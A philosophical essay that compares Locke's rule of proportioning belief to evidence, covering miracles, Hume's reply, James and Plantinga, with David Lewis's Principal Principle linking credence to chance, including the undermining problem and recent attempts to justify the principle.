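Boespflug and Pasnau object that Locke's only real reason for trusting intuitive knowledge is that nobody can resist it, and that the Quakers said the same of their inner light. In 1695, the year he told a friend he meant to write about enthusiasm, Locke himself wrote that the teaching of the Gospel had appeared to him "clearer than the noonday sun". He had reached this view by studying the New Testament rather than by waiting for a voice, but the feeling of clarity seems much the same.

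Locke's best reply is that intuition does not divide people as the inner light does. Everyone who understands the words agrees that white is not black. John Smith, a Cambridge preacher whom Locke thought an enthusiast, had already argued that only people who have defiled their souls with vice fail to see the truth. Barclay similarly says that those who approach God with pure hearts have access to him. But any sect can explain away its rivals in this way, so this does not help anyone choose between them. Anne Conway, a philosopher who became a Quaker, could suggest only that people pray for the ability to tell inspiration from melancholy.

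### The exception for miracles

Because Locke rejects the inner light as proof of revelation, he needs outward signs, which in practice are miracles. Very few people claim to have seen a miracle, so nearly everyone has to rely on reports. Yet his account of testimony seems to give such reports almost no weight as evidence. The king of Siam disbelieved an honest man who told him about ice, because it conflicted with everything the king had seen, and a resurrection is contrary to the experience of people everywhere.

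In IV.xvi.13 Locke allows an exception in "one case". When a supernatural event serves the purposes of a God who can change the course of nature, its strangeness does not weaken the assent due to fair testimony. He even says that such events may be "the fitter to procure belief" the more they go against ordinary observation.

A reader of the Gospels must first believe that an event happened and then conclude that God was behind it. Locke conflates these two steps here. The strangeness of the event supports the conclusion about God, because a cure that any doctor could manage would prove nothing, but it does not obviously make the event easier to believe.

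The exception can be consistent with the rule, however, because what counts as strange depends on what else a person knows. A woman who hears that a baker gave away all his bread on Monday will doubt it. She will doubt it much less if she knows that he had promised to do this whenever his daughter came home, and that his daughter came home that day. Her experience of bakers selling their bread is the same in both cases, but in the second it is only weak evidence of what this baker did on Monday.

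Rockwood defends Locke by comparing the ordinary course of nature to a poll of Democrats, which is poor evidence of what Republicans think. Natural events are good evidence about other natural events, but not about what happens when God chooses to intervene. Rockwood also finds in Locke a reason to expect miracles. Locke thinks reason can prove that God exists and wants people to behave well and believe rationally. Since few people can work out their moral duties for themselves, God has a motive to reveal them. And since he wants people to believe on evidence, he would supply a miracle as proof of the revelation.

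The philosopher Matthew Bagger objects that Locke's argument is circular, because Locke bases belief in Christianity on miracles and belief in miracles on the purposes of the Christian God. Rockwood answers that Locke learns about God's purposes from reason, not from Christianity, so the argument runs in one direction, from reason to miracles to Christianity. This seems to answer the objection adequately, though each step still has to be probable.

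If God confirms true revelations with miracles, we should expect some miracles, but it still doesn't follow that God sent this particular messenger. Suppose that one in every 1,000 people who claim to speak for God does so, and that a witness who is right 99 times in 100 reports that one of them worked a miracle. Even if God always gives his true messengers a miracle, and nobody else ever performs one, the report has only about a 9 per cent chance of being true. Otherwise, the witness is mistaken or lying about an impostor. Three independent, equally reliable witnesses would raise the probability to about 99.9 per cent.

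Locke is right that a person who expects God to intervene should not treat a miracle like a stone that fell upwards for no reason. But his claim that strangeness "lessens not the assent" at all is too strong, because false claims of miracles are common and a careful person has to take them into account.

Locke, in *A Discourse of Miracles*, defines a miracle as an event that a spectator can perceive but cannot understand, that seems to him contrary to the course of nature, and that he therefore takes to be divine. By this definition, the king of Siam might have called a frozen river a miracle. Weinberg points out that Locke allows spectators to revise their judgements. When Jesus calms a storm, one man believes at once, while another puts it down to luck or skill with the weather and believes only when he sees Jesus walk on the sea. A third suspects that a spirit is helping, until he sees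 Jesus cure a paralysed man with a word. The definition suits a rule about evidence as it appears to each person, but a convert who later learns more about nature may have to change his mind.

### Hume's reply

Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, says that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence", which is Locke's rule in brief. He uses it to argue that testimony should hardly ever persuade anyone of a miracle, and never of one meant to found a religion.

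Hume argues that people trust witnesses only because they have found that witnesses usually tell the truth. Experience can therefore count against testimony as well as for it. A miracle violates a law of nature, and people believe in laws of nature because they have never met an exception. So the evidence against any miracle is as strong as evidence from experience can be. A person who hears that a dead man has come back to life should ask whether it would be more miraculous for the report to be false or for the event to have happened, and reject the greater miracle.

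The question can be put in terms of probability. If M is the miracle and t the testimony, M is more likely than not, once the testimony is in, only if

p(M) × p(t given M) > p(not-M) × p(t given not-M).

Three honest ambassadors would have made ice about 99 per cent probable to the king of Siam. If experience gives a miracle a probability of only one in a million, four independent witnesses of the same quality would make it equally probable. The argument therefore does not show that testimony could never be enough, and Hume agrees. He says that if writers in every language reported that the whole earth had been dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, philosophers ought to accept the report and look for the cause.

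Hume thinks religious miracles never come close to this standard. He argues that none has had enough witnesses of undoubted good sense, education and honesty, that people enjoy hearing and repeating stories of wonders, and that such stories flourish mostly among the ignorant. These are claims about the historical record, and a defender of the Gospels could dispute them one by one. But the defender also has to show that the witnesses were independent, which is difficult when they were a small group of friends who knew each other's stories.

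Boespflug argues that Hume adopted Locke's account of testimony and used it against him. Hume doesn't state the rule of proportion until the chapter on miracles, as he might if he wanted to defeat Locke with Locke's own principle. His reasons for suspecting testimony also resemble Locke's six checks, since they include witnesses who contradict each other, are few in number, have doubtful character or have an interest in the story. Boespflug admits that Hume's last item, a hesitant or overheated manner of speaking, does not match Locke's "design of the author" very well. Hume also has his own version of the king of Siam, an Indian prince who refused to believe in frost and who, Hume thought, "reasoned justly".

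The similarities make it likely that Hume had read Locke on testimony with care, but they are weaker evidence that Locke was his target. The idea of matching belief to evidence was common among English writers before Locke, and Hume does not name him in the chapter. Hume opens with John Tillotson, an Archbishop of Canterbury, who had argued that nobody should accept the Catholic doctrine of the Mass on the apostles' testimony, because the evidence of one's own senses is stronger.

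Whoever Hume had in mind, he answers Locke's exception. He says that a miracle does not become "a whit more probable" because an almighty being is supposed to have caused it. People can learn what such a being is likely to do only from what it has done, and they have seen it keep nature regular. If Hume is right, no background evidence could make miracles less strange, and Locke's own rule requires people to reject reports of them.

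Rockwood thinks Locke has the stronger argument against Hume, but Rockwood's defence depends on Locke's claim to know God's purposes by reason. Someone who accepts that claim can consistently find miracles credible, while someone who doesn't should side with Hume. Locke and Hume share the principle of proportionality but disagree about what evidence people have. Locke's position is harder to defend, because he has to establish what God wants, while Hume needs only to show that nobody knows. The deists, who believed in God but rejected revelation, agreed with Locke that God cares how people behave, but thought people could learn enough through reason alone.

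### Rival miracles

Hume's last objection is that different religions report miracles, and each religion's miracles count against those of all the others. The evidence then cancels out, as it does when one witness says a coin landed heads and an equally reliable witness says it landed tails.

*Locke and Hume on competing miracles* (Rockwood, 2022) shows that Locke already had replies to an objection of this kind. Locke thinks that fewer miracles compete than one might suppose. He argues that the miracles of Moses support Christianity as well as Judaism, and that polytheists do not use a miracle by one god to deny the others. He also says that Muhammad did not claim to prove his mission by miracles, though some Muslims would disagree, and others regard the Quran itself as the miracle.

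When miracles compete, Locke thinks the greater power settles the matter. Pharaoh's magicians also turned their rods into serpents, and if the contest had ended there, nobody could have known whom to believe. But Moses then produced lice, and the magicians could not. Locke argues that God would never allow a lie to have stronger support than the truth he had revealed.

That is persuasive for someone standing in Pharaoh's court, but much less so for someone reading about it. A writer can claim that a man raised ten people from the dead as easily as that he raised one, so the size of a reported miracle doesn't show how reliable the report is. Locke says that a person who believes the history puts himself in the place of the spectator, but the reader must first decide whether to believe it.

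Hume's complaint is also less general than he thinks, because evidence for rival theories does not always cancel out. Rockwood gives a counterexample from the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, in which someone draws a marble from one of two urns. Urn A holds a rough white marble, a smooth white one and a smooth green one, and urn B holds two rough green marbles and a smooth white one. If you learn only that the marble is white, it probably came from A (2/3), and if you learn only that it is rough, it probably came from B (2/3). If you learn both, it must have come from A. But to use this example against Hume, a Christian would have to explain why reports of miracles in two religions are more like the evidence about the marble than the testimony of the two witnesses to the coin.

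### Believing without evidence

Locke and Hume both assume that religious belief needs evidence. Clifford made the demand more general in his 1877 essay, holding that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence. His reasons are social. People act on their beliefs and pass them on, so someone who believes carelessly, even about trifles, weakens everyone's habit of testing things.

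Clifford's rule concerns whether to believe at all, while Locke's concerns how firmly to believe. Clifford would tell a man with weak evidence for an afterlife not to believe in it, whereas Locke would let him lean weakly towards it. Clifford's rule also condemns only belief that goes beyond the evidence, so someone who refuses to believe a well-supported claim breaks Locke's rule (IV.xv.5) but not Clifford's. Clifford allows no exception for trivial matters, but Locke does not mind if people accept the first opinion they hear about Richard III's back. Locke also bases his rule on love of truth and obedience to God, and Clifford relies on neither.

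William James replied to Clifford in his lecture *The Will to Believe* (1896), arguing that a person may let his feelings decide a question when the evidence cannot settle it and the choice is live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if both options have some appeal to him, forced if he cannot avoid it, and momentous if a great deal depends on it and the chance may not return. James thinks that religion can present such a choice, since someone who waits for proof loses whatever good religion offers in this life, just as someone who rejects it does. He also says that evidence sometimes comes only after belief. For example, a man who refuses to trust people until they prove that they like him will make few friends.

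Locke could accept much of this as advice about action. Earlier in the Essay (II.xxi.70), he argues that the "bare possibility" of eternal rewards and punishments is reason enough to live virtuously. A person can therefore live by a religion while believing it only as firmly as his evidence supports. Similarly, a lonely man can act friendly without first being sure that anyone likes him. James would say that religion asks for more than behaviour, and that a half-convinced believer misses part of its benefit.

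Plantinga rejects the demand for evidence on different grounds. He thinks that belief in God can be "properly basic", meaning that a person may rationally hold it without inferring it from anything else, just as people believe that others have minds. Someone looking at the night sky may simply find himself believing that God made it. Plantinga follows John Calvin in supposing that God has given people a faculty that produces such beliefs. If the faculty is working as God designed it to, the beliefs have warrant, Plantinga's word for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. He concludes that a critic cannot show that belief in God is irrational without showing that it is false.

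Locke also lets people start from some things without proof, since he counts what they intuit, perceive or clearly remember as knowledge. The dispute is whether belief in God belongs among these starting points. Locke would ask how Plantinga's believer differs from the enthusiast. Part of the answer is that the believer does not conclude that his belief is true because he holds it strongly. He believes without an argument, and whether he is entitled to do so depends on where the belief actually came from.

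This avoids the circle but does not resolve Locke's worry, because a deluded man could be in exactly the same position as far as he can tell. Rockwood makes this point by adapting a case from the philosopher Laurence BonJour. Norman believes something because he thinks God revealed it to him. God did reveal it, but Norman has no evidence of this, so from his own point of view he is right only by luck.

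Plantinga allows that learning something against a basic belief can undermine it, so believers still have to take account of contrary evidence. But he reverses part of Locke's rule by holding that, when someone's faculties are working properly, the more firmly they hold a belief, the more warrant it has.

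## Locke's rule and David Lewis's Principal Principle

For beliefs that do need evidence, a modern philosopher can write the principle of proportionality in one line:

Cr(p) = P(p | E).

Cr(p) is a person's credence in the proposition p, and P(p | E) is the evidential probability of p given all her evidence, E.

In 1980 the American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) published a rule that looks very similar to Locke's but uses a different kind of probability. His Principal Principle ties a person's credence that a coin will land heads to the coin's chance of landing heads. That chance is a fact about the coin and the toss and does not depend on anyone's evidence.

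### What the formula adds to Locke

The formula settles some matters that Locke left open. It requires a person's confidence in p and in not-p to add up to 1, leaves out the weight of the evidence, and gives "preponderancy" a single meaning.

The formula omits the duty to gather evidence. Since E is whatever evidence a person has, a doctor can satisfy the formula without taking her patient's temperature. Locke would say she had not examined all the grounds.

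In *Living by Reason*, Plantinga reads Locke's probability as P(p | E), a relation between propositions that he takes to be objective and probably quasi-logical. For example, "Nine in ten of the swans in this park are white, and this bird is one of them" does not entail that the bird is white, but it strongly supports that conclusion, and on this reading it does so whether or not anyone notices. Plantinga adds in a note that Locke's remarks also fit other views, including Plantinga's own. The reading is consistent with the story of the king of Siam and the Dutch ambassador, who had different evidence but could have agreed about how strongly each body of evidence supported the existence of ice.

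Keynes based his theory on a relation of this kind and derived degrees of rational belief from it. In the preface to *A Treatise on Probability*, he places himself in the English tradition of Locke, Berkeley and Hume, though he names his Cambridge colleagues as his main influences.

In 1945 Rudolf Carnap distinguished between probability as the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and probability as long-run relative frequency. Lewis begins from this distinction but replaces confirmation with credence and frequency with chance, which a single toss can have even if nobody ever repeats it. He therefore gives up, at least as a starting point, the concept of probability that Plantinga finds in Locke.

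### Lewis's four questions

In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, Lewis introduces his Principle with four questions about a coin that someone will toss at noon. If you are sure that the coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and you know nothing else relevant, how strongly should you believe that it will land heads? Lewis answers, "50%, of course."

Lewis then adds evidence that seems to favour heads. The coin's centre of mass is displaced, it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, and duplicates of it have landed heads about 90 per cent of the time. If you remain sure that the chance of heads on this toss is 50 per cent, your credence in heads should still be 50 per cent. The evidence is relevant to the outcome only through the chance, and your view of the chance has not changed.

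Lewis accepts that it may be unreasonable to remain so sure. But he can still ask what a person who is stubborn about chances should believe about outcomes, just as a moral code that forbids robbery can also prescribe that anyone who does rob should rob only the rich.

In the third question, it is afternoon, and a fairly reliable witness has told you that the coin fell heads. Your credence that it did should now be close to 100 per cent, even though you are still sure that the chance of heads just before noon was 50 per cent.

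Finally, suppose you are unsure of the chance. You are 27 per cent confident that it is 50 per cent, 22 per cent confident that it is 35 per cent, and 51 per cent confident that it is 80 per cent. Your credence in heads should be the average of these chances, weighted by your confidence in each:

(0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 0.62.

### The Principle and its parts

Lewis's general rule is

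C(A | X and E) = x.

A is an outcome, such as the coin's landing heads, and X is the proposition that the chance of A at a given time is x. E is any admissible evidence that is compatible with X. C is a reasonable initial credence function, which assigns the credences a person might reasonably have before she has any evidence. The formula means that her credence in A, on the supposition that X and E are true, should be x.

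Lewis has a good reason to begin with someone who has no evidence, although nobody is ever in that position. A woman who has seen the coin land heads is certain that it did. If the rule applied directly to her present credences, she would have to be only half confident that it landed heads, on the supposition that the chance had been one half. Lewis instead has her start with an initial credence function and then conditionalize on what she learns, which means that her new credence in any proposition equals her old credence in it given what she has learned.

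X has to state a number for the chance. If Lewis required a person's credence to equal the coin's chance whatever it was, someone who had never examined a bent coin with a 90 per cent chance of heads would be irrational for not being 90 per cent sure of heads, which is absurd. Lewis agrees here with Locke, who held that grounds of probability influence a mind only as far as they appear to it.

Chance also changes over time. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at each fork. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42 per cent at the start, 26 per cent at 11:30 after some bad turns, and 78 per cent at 11:45. If she reaches the centre at 11:49, the chance is 100 per cent from then on. Lewis thinks the same is true of all past events, which no longer have any chance of having happened otherwise.

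### Which evidence is admissible

Lewis writes that he has "no definition of admissibility to offer", but he describes admissible evidence as evidence that affects credence about an outcome only by affecting credence about its chance. He compares it to a suspect's fingerprints on a trigger, which add nothing to the case against him once it is clear that he fired the gun.

Two kinds of information are generally admissible. One is history up to the time in question, including the results of earlier tosses and every detail of how the coin is made. The other is information about how chances depend on history, such as that any coin of a certain shape lands heads with a chance of 0.9. The Principle would be empty if nothing were admissible. It would contradict itself if everything were, because a person told how a fair coin landed would still have to be half confident that it landed heads.

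Bradley's *Chance as a Guide to Life* counts the fact that it has rained for the last three days as admissible evidence about whether it will rain tomorrow, but not the fact that everyone will be carrying an umbrella tomorrow. Information about chances can be inadmissible too. If the walker learned at 11:00 that her chance of success would be 26 per cent at 11:30, she would learn that she was going to make some bad turns.

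Lewis says that historical information is admissible only "as a rule", because the past might contain a seer or a time traveller who knows how the coin will land. Bradley thinks that if people could see the future, we should instead conclude that present chances depend on future facts, so that the chance of heads was never one half. On his view, nobody should be certain that something is true while thinking its present chance may be less than 1.

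Relativity raises a further difficulty, because the universe has no single "now" by which to date chances. *Quantum Measurement without Ontology* (2026) therefore makes chance relative to a point in space and time, and counts information as admissible only if someone there could in principle obtain it. Suppose a machine on Mars tossed a coin a minute ago. Light from Mars takes at least three minutes to reach the Earth, so nobody here can have learned the result, and relative to the Earth the chance of heads is still one half. Chance defined this way is a little closer to Locke's probability, because it depends on what someone in a certain place could know, though not on what anyone does know.

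### A coin of unknown chance

Suppose a coin is either fair, with a 0.5 chance of heads, or biased, with a 0.9 chance, and a person thinks the two equally likely. By the Principal Principle, her credence in heads should be

(0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.7.

She tosses the coin once and it lands heads. This result was more likely if the coin is biased, so she should become more confident that it is. By Bayes's theorem, her credence that the coin is biased becomes

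(0.5 × 0.9) / 0.7 ≈ 0.643,

and her credence that it is fair falls to about 0.357. For the next toss, her credence in heads should be

(0.643 × 0.9) + (0.357 × 0.5) ≈ 0.757.

If the first toss had landed tails, her credence in heads on the next would have fallen to about 0.567. After nine heads in ten tosses, it would be about 0.89, and she would be almost sure that the coin is biased.

She applies the Principal Principle when she uses 0.9 as the probability of heads if the coin is biased. The laws of probability alone do not require this figure. Lewis stresses that his Principle fixes such likelihoods, so that people who start with different opinions about the coin will usually come to agree as they see more tosses. Barrett and Chen (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, add that without a rule of this kind, we could not use evidence to decide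 between rival theories of chance in any principled way.

Locke's rule requires the same credences if her initial evidence supports the two hypotheses equally. But it also raises the question of whether she was right to think them equally likely, which Lewis's Principle leaves open. If she took the coin from a bag of a hundred coins, only one of which was biased, she should have begun with a credence of 0.504 in heads.

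### Where the two rules differ

After someone tosses a coin and covers it with his hand, the chance of heads is 1 or 0, but the evidential probability for an onlooker is still one half. Lewis also gets one half, by using the chance just before the toss.

The two rules also differ over mathematics. A theorem is true in every possible world, and Lewis's credence functions are distributions over possible worlds, so they all assign it a credence of 1. His theory therefore cannot represent the man who believes the theorem about triangles only because a mathematician affirms it. Locke thinks this man should believe it with some confidence, but not certainty.

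Locke's rule also governs a different attitude, how firmly a person should assent to something after examining the grounds, whereas Lewis's governs the conditional credences of someone with no evidence yet. Khawaja (2022), in *Rationalizing the Principal Principle for Non-Humean Chance*, explains that people put the Principle into practice later, by matching their present credences to their estimates of the chances.

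Locke excludes only other people's bare opinions. Anything else that bears on the question counts as evidence, including a witness's report that the coin landed heads. For Lewis, that report is inadmissible. He says you should be nearly certain of heads after hearing it, but he can't get that answer from the chance of the toss alone. He also needs to know how far to trust witnesses, which is among the things Locke's rule covers.

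The widest gap between them is in scope. Locke's rule applies to whether Julius Caesar lived in Rome, while Lewis's gives almost no help there. The present chance that Caesar lived is 1 if he did and 0 if he did not. A historian who is 0.99 sure that he lived should therefore be 0.99 sure that the chance is 1, and the calculation

(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × 0) = 0.99

only gives her back the figure she began with. She might ask instead about the chance in 200 BC, a century before Caesar's birth, that such a man would one day be born. That chance was tiny, and everything she knows about him is inadmissible at that date. Locke's rule covers such questions of history, but its user has to judge the strength of the evidence for herself.

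### From Locke's rule to Lewis's

Locke's rule yields Lewis's if one adds an assumption about evidential probability. Suppose a woman's total evidence is that a coin's chance of heads is 0.9 (call this X), together with some admissible evidence E. According to Locke's rule, her credence in heads should be

Cr(heads) = P(heads | X and E).

The rule goes no further on its own, because it contains no figure for the right-hand side. Now assume that evidential probability follows known chance:

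P(heads | X and E) = 0.9.

So her credence in heads should be 0.9. The same reasoning applies to any outcome A, any chance x, and any admissible evidence.

This is a conclusion about her present credence, and Lewis's Principle concerns initial credences. However, Lewis calls an initial credence function reasonable only if a person who began with it and always conditionalized would have reasonable beliefs, whatever she went on to experience. If Locke's rule is the standard of reasonable belief, her initial credence function must satisfy

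C(A | X and E) = P(A | X and E) = x,

and this is the Principal Principle.

The argument depends mostly on the added assumption, which is the Principal Principle stated for evidential probability instead of credence. Someone could keep Locke's rule and deny the assumption by holding, for example, that any evidence about a coin makes heads exactly one half probable. That would be foolish, but it would not violate the laws of probability. Locke comes near the assumption when he lists the "frequency and constancy of experience" among the things that make a proposition more or less probable (IV.xv.6). But frequency is only evidence of chance, since a fair coin can land heads 86 times in 100, though it is very unlikely to.

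A person can obey Lewis's rule and still break Locke's, as Lewis's own example of the stubborn person shows. This person has seen 86 heads in 100 tosses, remains sure that the coin is fair, and has a credence of one half in heads. She obeys the Principal Principle but breaks Locke's rule, since her certainty about the coin goes far beyond her evidence. The person who draws a coin from the bag and starts with a credence of 0.7 also obeys the Principle, because she averages the chances correctly, but she makes the mistake of ignoring the 99 fair coins.

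There is still a close connection between the rules, which appears when Lewis restates his Principle in terms of everything that has happened:

ch(A) = C(A | H and T).

Here ch(A) is the chance of A at a given time, H is the complete history of the world up to that time, and T is the complete theory of how chances depend on history. Lewis concludes that chance is what any reasonable initial credence becomes when conditionalized on H and T. In Locke's terms, chance is the evidential probability of an outcome for someone with the best possible admissible evidence. For such a person, the two rules would give the same answer.

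Lewis speculates that T might be the same in every possible world. In that case, a reasonable person who knew the whole of history could have only one set of credences. He finds it "not very easy to believe" that reason leaves so little leeway. Locke's rule, if it involves an objective relation between propositions, requires even more, because there must be a right degree of confidence for every body of evidence, including the limited evidence most people have. A reader who shares Lewis's doubt could still use Locke's rule, but only by allowing a range of reasonable credences on some questions.

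### Is there a historical link?

No scholar seems to have claimed that Lewis took his Principle from Locke, and Lewis's article does not cite Locke. Its closing note credits D. H. Mellor's *The Matter of Chance* (1971), whose view Lewis calls very close to his own. Barrett and Chen name two other forerunners. David Miller stated a related rule in 1966, and Brian Skyrms later wrote about the stability of credences that rest on known chances. According to *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020), the idea was already longstanding when Lewis named it.

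The Principle connects objective chance with degrees of belief, and both ideas existed separately in Locke's lifetime. According to Norton's *Chance Combinatorics*, seventeenth-century mathematicians had an objective notion of chance, based on counting the ways that dice can fall. They used it to work out fair bets, but not to measure belief. Locke wrote about degrees of belief but did not connect them with the chances of dice. Leibniz came closer when he proposed basing a logic of probability on games of chance.

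### The undermining problem

Lewis wanted to combine his Principle with what he called Humean supervenience, the view that everything about a world like ours, including its chances, depends on the arrangement of particular local facts. A coin's chance of landing heads is then fixed by the overall pattern of events and is not an extra feature of the coin. Lewis saw in 1980 that combining the two caused trouble for his Principle, and he later called chance the "big bad bug" in his philosophy.

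The difficulty appears in the simplest version of the view, on which the chance of heads is the proportion of heads among all the tosses that will ever take place. Suppose a coin will be tossed ten times in all and will land heads five times, so T is the theory that its chance of heads is 0.5. After four tosses, three have landed heads and six tosses remain.

According to T, the chance that all six will land heads is 0.5⁶, or 1/64. Since T and the history so far are admissible, the Principal Principle requires a credence of 1/64 in this outcome, given H and T. But if all six landed heads, nine of the ten tosses would have landed heads, so the chance of heads would have been 0.9 and T would have been false. Anyone who supposes that T is true should therefore give the outcome a credence of 0, which contradicts the 1/64 that the Principle requires.

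Philosophers call a future like this an undermining future, because it has some chance of happening but would make the theory that assigns it that chance false. Lewis took the chances to be those in the summary of all events that best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit, not simply the frequencies. On that view a few unusual tosses would not change the chances, but a long enough run of them would still undermine the theory.

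In 1994 Ned Hall, Michael Thau and Lewis published a repair, which philosophers call the New Principle:

C(A | H and T) = ch(A | T).

A person's credence in A should match the chance of A given that T is true, rather than the chance of A alone. T allows only two more heads, so the chance of six more given T is 0, and the contradiction disappears.

This changes the answers to some ordinary questions. If T is true and three of the first four tosses landed heads, two of the remaining six must land heads. A person who knows all this should be 1/3 confident of heads on the next toss, not 1/2. In practice the change hardly matters, because the sequences that determine chances are very long. If the sequence were a million tosses long, half of them heads, the New Principle would lower her credence after three heads in four tosses by only about one millionth. Lewis accepted that nothing would perfectly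 deserve the name "chance" on this view, though something could come close enough.

This problem does not count against Locke's rule. Someone whose evidence includes T has conclusive evidence that six more heads will not follow, so he should give that outcome a credence of 0. The added assumption that evidential probability follows known chance has to change. Evidential probability should instead follow chance given T, and Locke's rule then yields the New Principle by the same steps as before.

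Vranas, in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, argues that the Principal Principle might not contradict Humean supervenience, against seven works that had endorsed Lewis's argument that it does. Finn (2014), in *Humean Supervenience Rebugged*, thinks the problem is real but Lewis misdiagnosed it, so Lewis's repair fails. Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025), in *Formal consistency of the principal principle revisited*, give an exact account of how credences can fit "modest" chances. Chances are modest if they assign some probability to not being the true chances, as the 0.5 theory does when it allows six more heads.

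People who reject Humean supervenience avoid the problem. If a coin's chance of heads is a basic fact about it, six more heads would be a surprising run from a fair coin and would not show that the chance had been 0.9. But they have a harder time explaining why chance should guide anyone's beliefs.

### Why should belief follow chance?

A person can ignore chances without breaking any law of probability. She can be certain that a coin's chance of heads is 0.9 and have a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads, and her credences can still add up correctly. Lewis said in 1994 that he could dimly see how knowledge of frequencies might constrain rational credence, but not how knowledge of his opponents' "unHumean whatnots" could. Khawaja quotes Hall's conclusion that people who treat chance as basic must simply add the Principal Principle as a separate rule of rationality.

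*Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* reports that some philosophers think the Principle needs no justification, because it follows from the meanings of "chance" and "credence". On this view, someone who claims that a coin has a 0.9 chance of heads, but is no more confident of heads than of tails, has not understood the word "chance". That may be true of how people use the word, but it doesn't show that a coin has any property that should be called chance.

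Richard Pettigrew tried to derive the Principle from the goal of accuracy. His argument in *Accuracy, Chance, and the Principal Principle* (2012) assumed, roughly, that a credence is better the closer it is to the chance. Someone who doubts that chance should guide belief has no reason to accept this assumption. In *A New Epistemic Utility Argument for the Principal Principle* (2013), he instead measures accuracy by closeness to the truth, so a high credence in heads is good if the coin lands heads and bad if it doesn't.

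One common measure of inaccuracy is the square of the distance between a credence and the truth, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.9. The expected inaccuracy of a credence of 0.9, calculated with that chance, is

(0.9 × 0.1²) + (0.1 × 0.9²) = 0.09.

For a credence of 0.5 it is 0.25, and no credence does better than 0.9.

The argument also works when a person does not know the chance. Suppose she is 0.5 sure that the coin is fair, and otherwise thinks it has a 0.9 chance of heads. The Principle then requires her to be 0.7 sure of heads, but she is 0.8 sure. She could obey the Principle by changing her credences to about 0.47 that the coin is fair and 0.71 that it will land heads. Her total expected inaccuracy would then fall from 0.59 to 0.58 if the coin is fair, and from 0.35 to 0.34 if it is biased.

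*Accuracy-based arguments for the Principal Principle* (2013) gives the general proof. If a person's credences are not a mixture of the possible chance functions, some mixture is closer than those credences to every possible chance function, and so has better expected accuracy according to each of them. Pettigrew adds the norm that nobody should hold credences that are worse than some alternative in this way.

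Barrett and Chen report that Fabrizio Cariani and Matthew Kotzen have both criticised this norm because it may already assume deference to chance. A person who sees no reason to let chance guide her credences may see no reason to care about inaccuracy calculated with chances. The objection seems right, but the argument is still useful because it replaces a rule about particular credences with a much simpler idea, that one should not choose an option when another has a higher expected value under every possible chance function.

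Khawaja offers a similar defence for people who take chance to be basic. Suppose a man knows that a coin's chance of heads is 0.9 but treats each toss as an even bet. He will be more than 99 per cent confident that a thousand tosses will give between 450 and 550 heads, and the Lockean thesis implies that he should believe this outright. But the number of heads will almost certainly be close to 900, so his rule has an overwhelming chance of giving him false beliefs. Khawaja argues that people ought to form beliefs in ways that have a high chance of producing mostly true ones, and so should avoid such rules. This defence too depends on the assumption that a high chance of success is worth having. Khawaja replies that Humeans need a similar assumption, because nobody can see the whole pattern of events, and even Humeans can only say that their evidence about it is probably not misleading.

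### Work of 2025

Barrett and Chen give a derivation that does not appeal to accuracy. They begin with exchangeable credences, which depend on how many heads a sequence contains but not on their order. Someone with exchangeable credences about four tosses considers heads, heads, tails, tails exactly as likely as tails, heads, tails, heads. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a person with such credences about an endless series of tosses behaves as though she were tossing a coin of unknown bias and learning the bias from the results.

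An ordinary law of chance for a fair coin gives an endless run of heads a chance of zero but does not strictly rule it out, so the law does not determine what this person should think. To get from a chance of zero to a credence of zero, she would need a rule that connects chance with credence, which is the rule she is trying to prove.

Barrett and Chen therefore replace the ordinary law with one that excludes such sequences. Their law requires the results to form a random sequence, in a precise mathematical sense, with heads half the time in the long run. Someone with exchangeable credences who accepts this law must rule out every bias except one half. Her credence in heads must be 0.5 on every toss, whatever the earlier results. For a finite number of tosses this holds only approximately, but the error shrinks towards zero as the number grows.

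The derivation avoids the circularity that may affect Pettigrew's, but it needs strong premises. It requires an unusual kind of law under which some sequences are impossible, though most people would call them only extremely unlikely. It also assumes that the order of tosses does not matter. Barrett and Chen defend this assumption as a precise form of induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past, and concede that Hume was right that induction has no non-circular justification. They have shown that someone who already reasons inductively and accepts their kind of law must also accept the Principal Principle.

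In *Chance as a guide to life*, Bradley (2025) argues that when two actions have the same two possible outcomes, a person should choose the one that gives the better outcome a higher chance. This rule about choice also constrains belief. For example, a woman knows that the chance of heavy rain next month is 0.6, but her credence in it is only 0.4. Someone offers her a prize if it rains heavily, or the same prize if a fair coin lands heads. If she acts on her credences, she will choose the coin, which gives her a lower chance of the prize. To choose well whatever bets she is offered, she has to match her credence to the chance.

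Lewis had argued in the other direction, that chance guides action because it guides credence. Bradley shows that his rule, together with weak assumptions about rational choice, implies a version of the Principal Principle, but the Principle does not imply his rule. A sceptic could still ask why she should prefer a higher chance of what she wants, but that question is much harder to take seriously. Bradley's argument therefore seems the most persuasive of these, at least for anyone who has to make choices.

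### Does Locke's rule need a justification too?

Locke's rule seems at first easier to justify than Lewis's. It is puzzling that a fact about a coin should determine what people ought to believe. It is less puzzling that evidence should, since evidential probability already measures how strongly the evidence supports a belief. Asking why confidence should be proportional to that support may seem like asking why people should believe what they have good reason to believe.

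But this answer works only if evidential probability means reasonable credence, and then Locke's rule is just the advice to have reasonable credences, which is sound but not much help. If evidential probability is instead an objective relation between propositions, as Keynes thought, the rule has real content. But a sceptic can then ask, as Lewis did about his opponents' chances, why that relation should guide anyone's beliefs and how anyone can find out what it is.

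Pettigrew's kind of argument would be circular in the same way here. On the measure used above, a credence that matches the evidential probability always has the best expected accuracy, if one calculates the expectation with evidential probabilities. Someone who doubts that those probabilities should guide her will not be persuaded by that calculation.

In one way, Locke's rule is harder to justify than Lewis's. Khawaja can appeal to a theorem that, over many independent tosses, credences that match the chances will very probably match the frequencies of the results. No such theorem applies to a person who follows misleading evidence. The king of Siam could have matched his credences to his evidence on every question about cold countries and been wrong about most of them.

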